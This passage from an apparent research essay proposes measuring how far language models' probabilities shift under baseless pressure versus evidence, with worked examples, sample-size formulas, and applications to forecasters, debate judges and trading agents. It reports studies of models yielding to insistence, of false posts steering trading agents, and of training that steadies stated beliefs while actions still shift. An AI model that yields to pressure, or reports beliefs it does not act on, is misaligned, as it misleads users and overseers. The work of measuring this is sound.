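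A single γ can also hide how the effect of each push changes as pushes accumulate. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that reason about images, appeals to authority worked better than appeals to social consensus after one push, but worse after several. Lu and Zhang found that one slanted article moved forecasts by 13 points and ten moved them by 27, only about twice as far. Averaging across people can mislead too. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people, who reported their belief after every message. About half of them barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then went part of the way back, so the average change describes neither group.

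To test for a curve, the study should estimate γ from conversations with one or two pushes and use it to predict the shift after eight pushes. If the prediction is poor, the study should report the whole curve. Fitting separate coefficients for messages that support and oppose the model's current view would reveal any asymmetry. A final reading after the unrelated text or the retraction measures the recovery.

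### Two models that start at 80%

Suppose two models, one steady and one pliable, both assign a claim a probability of 80%. Each time a user insists without evidence that the claim is false, the steady model's log-odds fall by 0.05 and the pliable model's fall by 0.60.

| | Steady model | Pliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| After 1 push | 79% | 69% |
| After 3 pushes | 77% | 40% |
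| After 5 pushes | 76% | 17% |
| First push that takes it below 50% | 28th | 3rd |
| Depth, in pushes per unit of log-odds | 20 | 1.7 |

After one push, both models still rate the claim as more likely true than false, so a test that sends one objection and counts flips would give them the same perfect score. A five-push test would distinguish them, but only by recording that one flipped and the other didn't. Its results wouldn't show that the steady model would flip at the 28th push.

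The prediction assumes that each push has the same effect. If the total shift grows with the square root of the number of pushes instead, the pliable model holds out until the 6th push and the steady model until the 769th.

The steady model isn't necessarily better. If a user produces the 1900 guidebook, whose omission of the bridge has a size of −1.10, a model at 80% should fall to 57%. If the steady model's β is only 0.2, it falls to 76%, as far as it would after five baseless pushes. The pliable model might have a β of 1 and fall to 57%, as it should. It would then be the better model for a user who brings good evidence, although the steady model would still be better for one who merely insists.

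### What the measurement costs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that an experiment needs. It compares two models, but it applies equally well to two readings of one model. For the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it becomes

n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the shift to detect, σ is the noise in a single reading, K is the number of readings before and after on each claim, and ω is the variation in the true shift between claims. Suppose σ is 0.5, which is about eight percentage points at 80%, and the true shift is the same for every claim. With one reading before and one after, detecting the steady model's shift of 0.05 takes

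7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,570 pairs

or 3,140 readings for one kind of push. The pliable model's shift of 0.60 takes only 11 pairs, so the cost is mainly in showing that a good model is nearly immovable. Sending more pushes helps. If their effects add up, eight pushes shift the steady model by 0.40, and 25 pairs are enough to detect it.

True shifts will differ between claims. If ω is 0.3, the experiment needs about 1,850 claims with one pair of readings each, or 440 claims with ten pairs each. Even with unlimited readings per claim, it would need 283 claims. Related claims add less information than unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage.

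Noise varies widely between models. Guo and Cui repeated each question three times, and the typical standard deviation was 11.55 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for Qwen3-8B. Some random variation is useful because it lets the average fall between round numbers. If a model with no noise always rounds to the nearest five, it will answer 80% both before and after a small push, however many readings the experimenter takes.

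### Readings near 0% and 100%

Rounding loses the most information at the ends of the scale, where some models give many of their answers. In *Rescaling confidence*, Qwen3-30B answered 100 out of 100 more than half the time. When answers are rounded to the nearest five, a reading of 95% covers a range of 1.15 in log-odds, and the steady model would need 23 pushes to cross that range. A reading of 100% means only that the log-odds are above 3.66.

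Where token probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can treat a reading of 100% as "at least 3.66", instead of inventing an exact value, and use a regression designed for such limits. Dropping the claims that get this reading would be simpler, but the results would then apply only to claims the model is unsure about, which are probably not the ones where people most want it to hold its position.

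### Average depth and the weakest point

A model with an average γ of 0.05 can still be easy to move on some claims. It could lose 0.02 per push on 95% of claims and 0.62 on the other 5%. An adversary needs only one claim from that 5%, where the model would be as shallow as the pliable model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly rare weaknesses turn up. If a share q of queries is below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − qⁿ. If a model has weak points on 5% of claims, someone who tries 50 claims at random has a 92% chance of hitting at least one. A tester who samples 50 claims the same way has an 8% chance of finding none.

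Finding out which claims are weak is harder. With 11 pairs of readings on each of 1,000 claims, a tester would detect about 40 of the 50 weak ones, but noise would make about 30 others look weak. The tester would therefore need new readings on all of the roughly 70 claims that looked weak.

Reducing the average may leave the worst case hard to predict. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if safety training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the distribution's tail doesn't change, and a forecast from a small sample may still underestimate the worst case. A depth study should therefore report three figures: the average, the shallowest 5% of claims, and the largest shift that a determined search could produce within a stated budget and repeat in new conversations. The largest shift found is only a lower limit on the model's weakness, since a better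 search might find a larger one.

### Whether simpler measures would do

The procedure would be hard to justify if a simpler measure predicted the same outcomes. One candidate is the model's confidence before the challenge. In Lee's experiments, if we pair a correct answer that the model later abandoned with one that it kept, the abandoned answer had the lower starting confidence in 72% to 80% of pairs. Another candidate is whether the model can solve the problem alone. On hard logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to the user in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle and in 3.5% when they could.

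These are strong predictors of flips, but they leave a lot unexplained. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. Li and colleagues changed the internal activations of two 8-billion-parameter models to produce the same estimate that a record of coin tosses would have produced. A neutral passage left this estimate in place, but 16 new tosses undid it, which could not have been predicted from the starting estimate.

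A fair comparison would first use the starting probability, the model's ability to solve the problem and the result of a one-push test to predict which answers flip after eight pushes. It would then add β and γ, estimated on other claims, and check whether the predictions improve for claims and models not used in the fitting. For a single model, the simple measures may well be enough. Depth is more likely to improve the predictions when two models start with the same confidence, like the pair at 80%, or when the dispute is long.

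### What training on the score could do

Rewarding only a low γ could weaken a model's response to evidence, as often happened when Ma and colleagues trained models to resist pressure. They found that the model components that drive yielding to pressure overlap substantially with those that drive responding to evidence, which likely explains the effect. Developers should therefore also reward a β near 1.

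Even an average γ of zero can be misleading, because movements toward and away from the pressure can cancel out. When Guo and Cui instructed Gemma 3 12B to resist pressure, its average movement in the direction of the pressure fell by 9.0 percentage points, but its total movement, ignoring direction, rose by 6.7 points because it now often moved the opposite way. A study should therefore report the absolute movement as well.

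Training could also steady a model's stated probabilities while its behaviour continues to shift. Guo and Cui found a similar split between judgement and action in Qwen3-8B without any such training. When the model chose between supporting a claim, opposing it and being uncertain, evidence influenced it more than pressure did. When it recommended an action in the same scenarios, pressure influenced it and evidence had no clear effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) recorded 682 occasions on which an agent's preferred action changed. Only 14 of these changes came with a change between right and wrong in any of the agent's six reports about its surroundings. This is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because an agent can change its plan for good reasons without changing its view of the facts, and the count misses changes in confidence.

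To test for this, developers could measure β and γ before and after training with readings that the training didn't use, such as recommended actions and bets. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If training lowers γ in the stated percentages but not in the bets, it has changed what the model reports more than how the model responds.

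### AI forecasters

Someone choosing between forecasters would need to measure how easily each one moves as well as how accurate it is, because accuracy alone doesn't show this. Lu and Zhang compared two versions of a forecaster built on the same small model, one of which kept fewer articles and was told to be cautious. The cautious version was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.250 for the other. But five slanted articles moved it further, by 22 points versus 18, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. In Igoe and colleagues' experiments with scientific evidence, however, the model whose log-odds moved furthest also had the worst Brier score.

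The coefficients could also help correct a forecaster. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the news it reads and multiplies the total by a constant. If tests showed that a system like this had a β of 2, setting the constant to 0.5 would correct its response to evidence, but would only halve its response to empty repetition, which should be zero.

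The measurement should cover the whole system, not just the language model. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested forecasting systems built on five frontier models and found that a false article's influence depended on whether the search retrieved it, not on whether the model treated it as true. A deep model could therefore still produce bad forecasts if the search retrieved false articles.

### Models that judge debates

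A judge has to change its probabilities when it hears a good argument, so the model that moves least would be a poor choice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims more accurately after hearing one adviser argue for the right answer, and much less accurately after hearing one argue for the wrong answer. Newer models have superseded both, but the trade-off is general. A good judge would have a high β and a low γ.

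Judges also face pressure when they see each other's opinions. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that after one round of discussion, judges changed between 0.7% (GLM-5-Turbo) and 26.1% (Doubao-Seed-1.6) of their verdicts, and 96% of the changes went toward the majority. Replacing the real opinions with random ones barely altered the ranking of the judges, and most of the changes also occurred when judges took a second look without seeing anyone's opinion. The tendency to change a verdict therefore seems to be largely a property of the model, so it might be possible to measure it in advance. But a change on a second look may be noise, reconsideration or deference, and only repeated readings with pushes in both directions would distinguish them.

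A judge that has learned something from a debate should also revise its view of related claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests this by staging a debate on one statement and then asking the judge about another on the same topic, such as supersonic aircraft. A depth study could add such a question to each conversation with little extra work.

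### Trading agents that read public posts

Some brokers now let customers connect AI agents that trade shares on their behalf. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) reported about 10,000 simulated decisions by such agents on 15 US stocks. False news changed the main agent's decision in 62% of the tests, while 150 repeat runs without false news produced no changes. Superficial signs of credibility could matter more than the claim itself. The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 were also vulnerable to the most effective kind of false report.

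The share of changed decisions varied widely around that average, from 34% to 87% depending on the stock. One kind of false information changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold and 12% when it had been about to buy. Wang and Saxena also report that, for each of 22 types of event, there was at least one stock on which false news changed the decision every time, although the averages for the broader categories ran from 26% to 67%. Someone who can choose the stock can therefore change the agent's decisions much more often than the overall average suggests.

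Because the study counts changed decisions, it can't show how much of this variation comes from depth. Suppose an agent buys when it thinks a rise is more than 60% likely, sells below 40% and holds in between. If a false report lowers its log-odds by 0.7, an agent that started at 55% drops to 38% and sells instead of holding. An agent that started at 80% drops to 67% and still buys. Depth is the same in both cases, but the starting distance from a threshold is different. Recording each agent's probability before and after each report would show whether the agents in the study also differed in their starting distance from a threshold.

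An operator could use that measurement to set a safety margin. Suppose no single unverified post can raise the agent's log-odds by more than 0.7, and the operator wants the agent to buy only when its estimate is 60% or above. The agent should then wait for 75% whenever its estimate includes such a post, because the estimate would still have been about 60% or more without it. The 0.7 has to be the worst case, because whoever writes a false post will choose the stock and the wording.

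The margin matters beyond a single account. Wang and Saxena warn that many agents read the same news and react alike, so one false post could push many portfolios in the same direction at once. How far the price moved would depend on the size of that initial push, which depends on the model's depth, and on the depth of the market.
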